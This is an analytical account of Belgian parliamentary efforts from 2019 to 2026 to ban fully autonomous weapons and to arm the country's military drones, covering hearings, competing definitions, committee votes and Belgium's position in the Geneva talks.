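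Buysrogge also argued that the resolution's request never to deploy killer robots left little room for interpretation. This is hard to reconcile with his main objection, because a term too vague for a law would also be too vague for the armed forces to know what they could not deploy. A criminal prohibition does need more precision than a request to ministers, but Top had offered to supply it. The committee rejected the first article by 5 votes to 4 with 1 abstention, which defeated the whole bill.

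Verduyckt and two colleagues tried again after the 2019 election with *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006* (Verduyckt, 2019; DOC 55 0322), which repeated the earlier text almost unchanged. It even kept the old item number in one place, although the list had since grown. The committee did not begin discussing the bill until 5 May 2021.

That spring Guillaume Defossé and other Ecolo-Groen members proposed a companion resolution, DOC 55 2087. They wanted the government to work for a binding treaty against producing, stockpiling, trading and using lethal autonomous weapons. If the CCW could not reach consensus, they wanted Belgium to negotiate a treaty elsewhere with like-minded countries, as states had done for mines and cluster munitions. The 2018 resolution had left open what to do when a few governments block the CCW talks in Geneva.

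Defossé and colleagues also said a definition should at least cover any system that can decide by itself to select and attack people, or targets with people in them. Finally, they asked for national rules against using fully autonomous weapons and against research aimed at developing them.

### The hearing of 10 November 2021

The committee examined both texts at one hearing. Much of the 2017 hearing had been about whether to ban autonomous weapons at all, but by 2021 the Red Cross and the campaigners were proposing to ban some and regulate the rest.

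Frédéric Casier and Laura De Grève, who spoke for the French- and Dutch-speaking Red Cross societies, kept the broad definition of an autonomous weapon. Under it, the user switches the weapon on but does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile".

Casier and De Grève argued that this clashes with the law of war, because the facts can change after a person activates the weapon. A fighter may surrender or be wounded, and a house used by soldiers may become an ordinary home again. The attacker has to keep checking and call off the strike if necessary, and they did not believe anyone could program a machine to do this in changing surroundings. They also thought war crimes would be hard to prosecute, since a conviction usually requires intent and a machine has none.

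They wanted states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all others they proposed a combination of limits:

- targets that are military by nature;
- a restricted area, duration and scale of force;
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
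- a person who supervises the weapon and can intervene or switch it off in time.

Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, proposed nearly the same structure. In *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons*, she said the ban on targeting people should be fairly easy for most states to accept, because few automatic anti-personnel systems were in use and armies chose not to use the automatic mode of certain sentry guns. The second ban would cover weapons that an operator cannot meaningfully control, for example because machine learning built the target profile or the weapon keeps learning during use. Minor noted that the Belgian bill already aimed at weapons without meaningful human control and advised the committee to add a specific ban on weapons that target people.

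Daan Kayser of PAX, who had also spoken in 2017, supported both bans and stressed that campaigners did not want to prohibit every autonomous weapon. He hoped Belgium would be the first country to ban developing and trading fully autonomous ones.

This approach largely solves the problem of the frigate, which had troubled the committee since 2017. A ship's missile defence can count as an autonomous weapon and still be lawful, as long as it fires at missiles and the crew keep it within limits, so legislators no longer have to describe it as merely "automated".

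Naessens presented the defence ministry's position, which had changed since 2017. Belgium now called a weapon autonomous if it could select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, or without permanent human involvement or control. He said this was close to the Red Cross definition. But the ministry wanted to ban only "fully autonomous" systems, which it described as designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control. Naessens said that such weapons did not exist, that armies had no use for them because they would be unreliable, and that existing law prohibited them.

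The ministry would regulate the rest, with legal review of new weapons and human-machine interaction from design to retirement. The armed forces would therefore give up nothing under its proposed ban, which would not cover a munition that seeks out and attacks people on a commander's orders. But Naessens did weaken one of the usual arguments against legislating, the lack of an agreed definition. He said this was not holding up the Geneva talks, and that international law does not define "weapon" either.

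He saw little point in a purely Belgian ban. The Red Cross gave priority to an international framework, but its answer on national law differs between the Dutch and French versions. According to the Dutch version, which is much more helpful to Verduyckt, an international framework does not rule out stricter additional national rules, while the French version leaves room for national rules that would, for instance, put the framework into effect.

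### Can a ban apply only to offensive weapons?

At the same hearing, Jasper Pillen (Open Vld) asked whether a ban could cover only offensive use, so that ships could still stop incoming missiles and torpedoes. Buysrogge asked whether automation might be the best protection against hypersonic weapons. He also said the 2018 resolution ruled out using killer robots offensively, but the resolution's request made no exception for defence.

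The witnesses who addressed the distinction between defensive and offensive systems advised against it, including those who disagreed about a national ban. Kayser said that armies can quickly convert a defensive system into an offensive one and that the ethical objections apply to both. Naessens thought that the boundary was often too hard to draw and that any ban on a weapon should therefore be general and absolute. Minor preferred to ask how a system works and how much control people have over it.

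Maaike Verbruggen, a specialist in weapons technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gave an example of how defensive weapons can be dangerous too. Patriot air defence batteries had shot down friendly aircraft because soldiers trusted the computer too much and did not notice that it had misidentified the planes. Defossé asked what would happen if a defensive weapon over Belgium mistook an airliner for a fighter.

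Verduyckt nevertheless relied on the distinction when the committee returned to the bill on 17 April 2024. He said the bill concerned only offensive weapons that target people. Buysrogge replied that technology and the world had changed profoundly since 2018, and that Belgium now had to invest in autonomous defences, such as automatic air defence, where artificial intelligence could outperform systems with human input. He thought a binding ban might hold back this work, since offence and defence are often hard to separate. Verduyckt called Buysrogge's position contradictory and said the bill did not prevent anyone from using new technology.

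Buysrogge had the stronger argument about offence and defence, and the witnesses had largely agreed with him. But he was inconsistent about the alternative to the bill. He said he preferred the spirit of the Ecolo-Groen resolution because it aimed at an international treaty, but the resolution also asked for Belgian rules against research and use, which were what he feared from the bill.

Hendrik Bogaert (CD&V), who supported the bill, suggested that a better test would be whether the target is human or purely material. The committee adopted wording closer to this test than to Verduyckt's description.

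### The definition adopted in April 2024

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Artikelen aangenomen in eerste lezing* (2024) replaces "killer robots" with "fully autonomous weapon systems". These are weapon systems that, without human control, can both select, search for, identify or detect a human target or a target where a human is present, and attack a human or such a target.

Verduyckt told the committee that amendments had removed the word "lethal" to follow recent international thinking. The article he filed in 2019 did not contain the word, so an earlier amendment had probably added it. Without it, the ban also covers weapons that only injure people. The explanatory note referred to weapons without "meaningful" human control, but the adopted definition refers only to weapons without human control. A manufacturer could argue that an operator who watches a screen and approves every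 strike within a second provides some control, however poor.

In another respect the definition is stricter than the Red Cross proposal, which would have banned autonomous attacks on people but allowed some on military objects, within limits. "A target where a human is present" also covers crewed tanks, warships and piloted aircraft. An air defence system that can fire only at missiles and uncrewed drones would have remained legal. One that could also shoot down a piloted bomber without human control would have been banned, even if Belgium used it only to defend itself. Because the wording depends on what a weapon can do, a system might have been banned for having an automatic mode that its crew never switched on.

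| Part of the bill | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| New title | 9 | 3 |
| Article 1, constitutional basis | 10 | 2 |
| Definition | 9 | 4 |
| Addition to the list of prohibited weapons | 9 | 4 |
| Related change to another article of the Act | 8 | 4 |

Ponthier does not name the members behind each vote. The committee also voted 13 to 0 against an amendment from Maria Vindevoghel of the radical left PVDA-PTB.

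### The second reading that never took place

Darya Safai (N-VA) then asked for a second reading, as the Chamber's rules allow, so the committee had to hold one before it could finish with the bill. On 2 May, Francken, Buysrogge and Safai (2024), in *Amendementen*, proposed to ban only autonomous weapons that fail to respect distinction and proportionality because they are unreliable, cannot tell civilian from military targets, have effects that nobody can limit, or cause unnecessary suffering. All other fully autonomous weapons would be legal for the armed forces if their compliance with the law could be verified and a clear chain of legal responsibility ran from design to use.

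This would have reversed the bill's purpose. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so the ban would have added little, and the new article would have recognised other autonomous weapons as acceptable.

Francken and colleagues reasonably did not want to spare tanks, artillery and fighter aircraft merely because there are people inside, and on this point they were closer to the Red Cross than the adopted text was. But their drafting was poor. The Dutch name for the banned weapons means roughly "ineffective" systems, and the French name means systems that do not carry out their assigned missions. Read literally, the French name would not describe a weapon that massacred civilians as ordered.

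The Chamber dissolved for the election of 9 June 2024 before the committee held the second reading, and the bill lapsed. Safai's request came less than eight weeks before the election, which was enough to stop the bill. But the committee had spread its work on the text over seven meetings in three years, while Verduyckt's party and Ecolo-Groen were both in government.

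## Armed drones, a rejected ban and the armed forces' own use (since the June 2024 election)

While the committee worked on the killer robot bill, it also argued over whether Belgium should arm its drones. That dispute went back to 2018, when the government chose American drones that could carry weapons but left the decision to arm them to its successors. Steven Vandeput (N-VA), the defence minister at the time, said nobody could take the ethical and philosophical side of automating warfare lightly.

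Belgium ordered four MQ-9B SkyGuardians, which are large, remotely piloted aircraft. In October 2022 the armed forces advised that there was no legal or ethical objection to arming them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones*. Open Vld at first asked only for a study of the question, but by spring 2024 it had amended its draft resolution to demand an immediate decision. It had a majority in the committee with MR, CD&V, N-VA, Vlaams Belang and the centrist Les Engagés. Denis Ducarme (MR) said that Spain, Italy, France and Germany were also arming drones, and that as far as he knew those countries were not run by "bloodthirsty monsters". Guillaume Defossé (Ecolo) replied that drones create a climate of terror for civilians, and that other countries' choices were no reason for Belgium to do the same.

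Tim Vandenput (Open Vld) then withdrew the text before the vote, saying that the debate could serve as a basis for the next government. His party was governing with the greens, and Theo Francken (N-VA) accused it of letting the greens hold it hostage. The Brussels Times reported that the affair also stopped the socialist bill against killer robots, because the committee had too little time left to finish it.

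### The resolution to arm the drones

After the election, Peter Buysrogge (N-VA), the lead author of the 2018 resolution, filed a proposal (DOC 56 0370) to arm the drones. The committee discussed it at three meetings between November 2024 and January 2025, and asked for written opinions from the defence ministry, the Royal Higher Institute for Defence, GRIP, Pax Christi and CAPRI, a centre that studies international risks. The committee's report, Ponthier (2025), *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende het bewapenen van UAS capaciteiten van Defensie*, records the debate.

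Supporters mostly cited precision, crew safety and the war in Ukraine. Buysrogge pointed to an earlier ministry opinion that drones can strike much more precisely than crewed aircraft. Annick Ponthier (Vlaams Belang), who also wrote the report, attributed this to better technology and the number of people watching the target. Stéphane Lasseaux (Les Engagés) said that Belgian pilots can turn back until the last moment, even against what observers on the ground tell them, and he wanted a human to have the final say with drones too. He also relayed the defence institute's warning that the drones would need extra equipment, certification and crew training before they were fully operational, so a late decision would further delay the capability.

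Christophe Lacroix (PS) found it ironic that N-VA was demanding a step it had not dared to take when Vandeput was minister. Buysrogge answered that the security situation had changed fundamentally since then. Lacroix also wanted a proper ethical debate first, like the one France had held. He asked who would bear final responsibility for a strike, where the operator would be, and whether the drones could withstand jamming and cyberattacks. He quoted GRIP, which considered arming the drones technically feasible and legally possible but saw no consensus on whether it was tactically desirable or ethically preferable. GRIP also said the decision should depend on the kind of strikes Belgium would join and on how it would gather and analyse the intelligence behind them. This is a good answer to the argument from precision, since an accurate missile can still hit the wrong house if the intelligence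 is wrong.

Robin Tonniau, of the radical left PVDA-PTB, gave practical arguments against armed drones. He put the price at about 226 million euros for the four aircraft, before running costs, and 120,000 to 190,000 euros for each missile. He said that Belgium would need explicit American consent to use the armed drones, and that air defences could easily shoot them down. He argued that armed drones had not brought the political results governments hoped for in Afghanistan and the Sahel. He also feared that they make it easier to resort to force and dehumanise the opponent.

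Vooruit, the Flemish socialist party formerly called sp.a, dropped its opposition to armed drones. Nabil Boukili (PVDA-PTB) reminded the party that it had firmly opposed them at the end of 2022. Axel Weydts (Vooruit) confirmed that its position had changed profoundly with the geopolitical situation and said it would be irresponsible to lag behind both partners and enemies, but he still considered human control essential. Belga's *Belgian parliament committee approves plan to arm military drones* credits Vooruit with the amendment that keeps the drones under human control. The committee's report lists Buysrogge as first signatory of an amendment on this point, which passed by 13 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. Both accounts may be right, because he had announced that other groups would also sign his amendments. The amendments also asked Defence to write a doctrine for using armed drones.

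Staf Aerts (Ecolo-Groen) no longer rejected armed drones outright. He said Belgium could consider them under very strict ethical conditions, and proposed recording every use of one so that the committee could evaluate it. The committee rejected that proposal by 11 votes to 4. It also rejected, by 12 to 3, his new wording for the first request, which would have added a ban on using fully autonomous weapon systems. That wording also made other changes, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for autonomous weapons, but the majority did pass up a chance to repeat the promise of 2018.

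On 22 January 2025 the committee adopted the amended resolution by 11 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. N-VA, Vlaams Belang, MR, Les Engagés, Vooruit, CD&V and Open Vld voted for it. Boukili voted against, and Aerts and the two PS members abstained.

The government has since moved from the principle of arming its drones to buying missiles for them. BRF's *Europäische Raketen für belgische Drohnen* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Francken, by then defence minister, discussed the last details of an order for European-made missiles with the head of the manufacturer MBDA at a British air show. Buying the missiles in Europe reduces one kind of dependence on the United States, but it does not fully answer Tonniau's objection, because the aircraft Belgium ordered are still American.

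### Does arming drones contradict the 2018 resolution?

Despite its title, the 2018 resolution asked the government to keep only killer robots out of Belgian operations, so arming a SkyGuardian, which has a pilot, does not go against that request. Kjell Vander Elst (Open Vld) argued similarly in the new debate that a drone is under human control and has nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

The request to campaign for a worldwide ban causes a conflict only on the broader reading of the Dutch text. Belgium would then be buying missiles for a type of weapon it is supposed to be trying to outlaw. The narrower French reading is more plausible, so the two resolutions are probably compatible. Still, the Chamber put armed drones in the title of a ban in 2018, and it is hard to believe that the drafters would have chosen that title in 2025. The human control that made armed drones acceptable to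 Vooruit would also mean little if software selected the targets and a hurried operator merely confirmed them.

### The Aerts bill and the written opinions

Aerts and eight other Ecolo-Groen members had meanwhile revived the plan for a national ban. Their bill, DOC 56 0095, dates from 10 July 2024, a month after the election. Aerts and Maouane reused the definition the committee had adopted in April, which covered weapons that can select and attack a person, or a target where a person is present, without human control. They also restored the word "lethal", which the committee had removed.

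The committee asked for written opinions from the Council of State, the Chief of Defence, the International Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the French Institute of International Relations. The Council of State is Belgium's highest administrative court and advises parliament on draft laws. Its *Advies van de Raad van State Nr. 77.124/4 van 13 november 2024* (2024) found the definition precise enough, even though breaking the Weapons Act can lead to criminal penalties, and broadly in line with the usual meaning of the term. This weakened an objection that opponents had made since 2019.

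The Belgian Council of State's one reservation was that the definition might be too narrow, since a weapon can kill people without aiming at them. In 2023, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had used the Red Cross definition, which covers "targets" in general. The assembly excluded remotely controlled systems and automatic ones whose behaviour is wholly predictable. The Council of State accepted that the authors could legitimately choose a narrower ban, but advised them to make their intention clear.

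Aerts responded in January 2025 with a new definition. In his amendments, a fully autonomous weapon system is one that either

- can select and attack a human target without human control, or
- can select and attack a target while its human operator has no means of understanding, predicting and explaining how it works, or of predicting and limiting its effects.

These are close to the two bans the Red Cross proposed to the committee in 2021. Aerts dropped "lethal" again because the law of war protects people from injury as well as death. He also dropped targets "where a human is present". According to several of the written opinions, this phrase was hard to apply in practice. It could also have banned almost any autonomous attack on an object, unless the object was always and entirely deserted.

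This seemed to settle the problem of crewed tanks and warships, but Aerts wrote in the explanatory note that the ban would still cover weapons aimed at objects that very probably have people in or around them. A tank in battle nearly always has a crew, yet the definition itself mentions only a human target, so a manufacturer could not have been sure whether an autonomous anti-tank weapon was legal. Weapons outside the ban would not automatically become legal. Aerts wanted parliament to regulate them later and give the ministry's legal review commission clear guidelines.

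He also quoted the Chief of Defence, who had written, "In that sense, I am in favour of a ban on autonomous weapon systems." Ponthier's report on the bill reproduces this sentence without the passage before it, which would explain "in that sense". The general probably meant the ban that his ministry had supported since 2021, on weapons designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command. That ban would be much narrower than the one Aerts proposed, and favouring a ban does not mean favouring a purely Belgian one, so the quotation supports the bill less than it seems to.

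### Ukraine, FN Herstal and the case against a national ban

Opponents of the Aerts bill argued that Belgium's enemies already had fully autonomous weapons, whereas in 2017 the defence ministry had argued that such weapons did not exist and perhaps never would. While the parties were still negotiating a new government, Francken told the committee that Ukraine needed these weapons to win the war and that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran used them without any restraint. He called a complete ban on research and development unrealistic and said that FN Herstal, the Belgian arms manufacturer, was fully engaged in this work. He considered the earlier hearings out of date.

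Aerts agreed that Ukraine had to win but questioned whether it should do so with this type of weapon. He asked whether members would reason the same way if Russia used chemical or biological weapons. The comparison shows that an enemy's conduct does not settle what is acceptable, but it holds only if autonomous weapons belong in the same class as chemical ones, which was the point in dispute. The bill would also have left Ukraine free to make and use any weapons it wanted. It could have affected Ukraine only through Belgian production, or if Belgium had wanted to send weapons of its own.

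The industrial objection was more concrete because the bill, unlike the 2018 resolution, would have made it illegal to produce these weapons in Belgium, even for foreign armies. Francken did not say which FN Herstal products he meant, so it is unclear how much the company stood to lose. A year later Lieutenant Colonel Dirk Naessens, a permanent member of the Belgian negotiating team in Geneva, wrote in *Les armes autonomes et les défis de leur régulation* (2025) that Belgium did not develop autonomous weapons independently and relied on foreign suppliers. That is hard to reconcile with Francken's remark, unless the company was working on components or on weapons that keep an operator.

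Ponthier gave the fullest defence of autonomous weapons. She argued that artificial intelligence may find and hit targets more accurately than soldiers do, and that a machine feels neither stress nor fear. She expected that if Belgium banned such weapons, its enemies would build more of them to exploit the advantage, so she thought it ethically right to provide a counterweight. She saw no gap in responsibility, because whoever programs the settings answers for violations. Naessens, however, writes that Belgium wants to hold the existing chain of command responsible, but that this can become complicated when a system decides without meaningful human supervision.

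Ponthier cited loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, as an example of fully autonomous weapons already in enemy hands. The French version of the report calls these "munitions téléopérées", or remotely operated munitions. Some have an operator who confirms the target, and the bill would not have banned those as long as the operator had control and could understand and limit what they do. So the existence of loitering munitions does not by itself prove that Belgium's enemies use the weapons the bill described.

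The parties in the middle wanted Belgium to press for an international ban but not to go first. Nawal Farih (CD&V) said her group opposed weapons that identify and kill people without human intervention, but that a Belgian law would not stop other countries and would leave Belgium weaker. Alain Yzermans (Vooruit) supported the bill, which largely repeated his own party's, but he warned against naivety and wanted Belgium to be able to fight on equal terms. Lacroix replied that Belgium had banned mines and cluster munitions even though other armies kept them. He also cited the French defence ministry's ethics committee, which had found that leaving decisions on the use of weapons to artificial intelligence would violate the French constitution, and wondered whether the same was true in Belgium, but nobody responded to that question.

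### The rejection of 26 March 2025

By the time the committee voted, N-VA, MR, Les Engagés, Vooruit and CD&V had formed a government with Francken as defence minister. Aerts repeatedly asked these parties to explain how they would vote, but none did. He called this a "next-level silence agreement" and told The Brussels Times that it showed incredible contempt for parliament. Vander Elst opposed the bill because it would hinder research and development in the defence industry, but he too hoped the majority would talk to the opposition more in future.

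The committee unanimously adopted the first article, which only states the constitutional basis. It then rejected the definition, the addition to the list of prohibited weapons and the related change to another article, each by 12 votes to 4, along with all three of Aerts's amendments. This left nothing of substance in the bill, so it fell without a vote on the whole text. The Brussels Times reported that no article won a majority, which is slightly wrong because the first one did.

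The committee did not record the votes by name, but its membership gives a good idea of who voted how.

| Group | Seats | Position during the debate |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA (government) | 3 | Against |
| MR (government) | 2 | None stated |
| Les Engagés (government) | 2 | Wanted further debate |
| Vooruit (government) | 1 | In favour, with reservations |
| CD&V (government) | 1 | Preferred an international ban |
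| Vlaams Belang | 2 | Against |
| Open Vld | 1 | Against |
| PS | 2 | In favour |
| Ecolo-Groen | 1 | In favour |
| PVDA-PTB | 2 | None recorded |

The 12 votes against match the combined seats of the government parties, Vlaams Belang and Open Vld. The other three groups have five seats, which would account for the four votes in favour if one member was absent. If so, Vooruit and CD&V helped defeat a ban that Vooruit had proposed in the previous parliament and that CD&V member Hendrik Bogaert had supported in 2024. The text had changed little since then, and the January amendments had brought it closer to the Red Cross's advice. The obvious difference is that both parties now governed with N-VA.

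### Rules, policy and purchases

The rejection left the Weapons Act without any mention of autonomous weapons. Belgian Defence still has to obey the law of war and submit new weapons to the legal review commission, including those it is only studying or developing. Naessens sees a difficulty with weapons that learn, since an algorithm that passed the review may later behave in ways nobody tested. He adds that the lack of specific rules on autonomous weapons makes the commission's work harder. Aerts had made a similar point when he asked for guidelines.

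Everything else is policy, which a minister can change without a vote in parliament. Naessens, an officer writing in a military journal, says that Belgium insists on meaningful human control, as the Red Cross does, but that states still disagree deeply about when a person must exercise it and how much is enough. He recommends that Belgium invest in technology for supervising weapons in real time and in a doctrine that limits their weaknesses. He also suggests joining European projects while building Belgian expertise in cybersecurity, data storage and certifying algorithms. His views do not commit the government.

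Francken's recent announcements concern weapons and technology that are not autonomous. On 30 November 2026 he confirmed that Belgium had fitted its F-16 fighters with laser-guided rockets to shoot down Russian drones more cheaply than with air-to-air missiles, according to Business AM's *België heeft zijn F-16-gevechtsvliegtuigen aangepast om Russische drones goedkoper te bestrijden* (2026). The laser guides the rocket to its target but does not choose the target, so the rockets are not autonomous weapons under any of the definitions the committee discussed.

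A month earlier he had signed a five-year partnership between Defence and Imec, a research centre in Leuven, on military and dual-use technology, including sensors and artificial intelligence. The Brussels Times' *Belgian defence sector signs 'historic' agreement with domestic tech research centre* (2026) reports that one of the first projects is secure battlefield communications. That project could reduce the need for autonomy, because a reliable link lets a drone's operator decide whether to attack. Better sensors and image recognition could serve both autonomous and operator-controlled weapons. The partnership is compatible with the 2018 resolution, which did not rule out military research.

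### Belgium in Geneva

In 2018 the Chamber wanted the government to campaign for a worldwide ban, but the position Naessens described at the end of 2025 was more reserved. Belgium remains active in the Group of Governmental Experts and is "not closing the door" to a process that could lead to a ban or to regulation with broad international support. According to Naessens, the Netherlands goes further and supports a legally binding instrument. Belgium, France and Germany insist on meaningful human control, while the United States and Russia prefer a more flexible approach. Belgium had also recently warned that terrorists and other armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons.

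In 2021 Naessens told the Defence Committee that the lack of an agreed definition was not holding up the talks. But in 2025 he called it a major obstacle to regulation, though he acknowledged that some experts consider a strict definition unnecessary or even harmful because technology would soon make it obsolete.

The condition of broad support is much the same as the one Didier Reynders set in 2019, and it leaves the decision largely to other countries. The CCW scheduled its seventh review conference for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, according to *AI in de defensiesector* (Bisconte de Saint Julien, 2026). If a single government blocked a ban there, Belgium would have to either wait or negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Defossé proposed in 2021. Naessens's wording allows the second option but does not commit Belgium to it.
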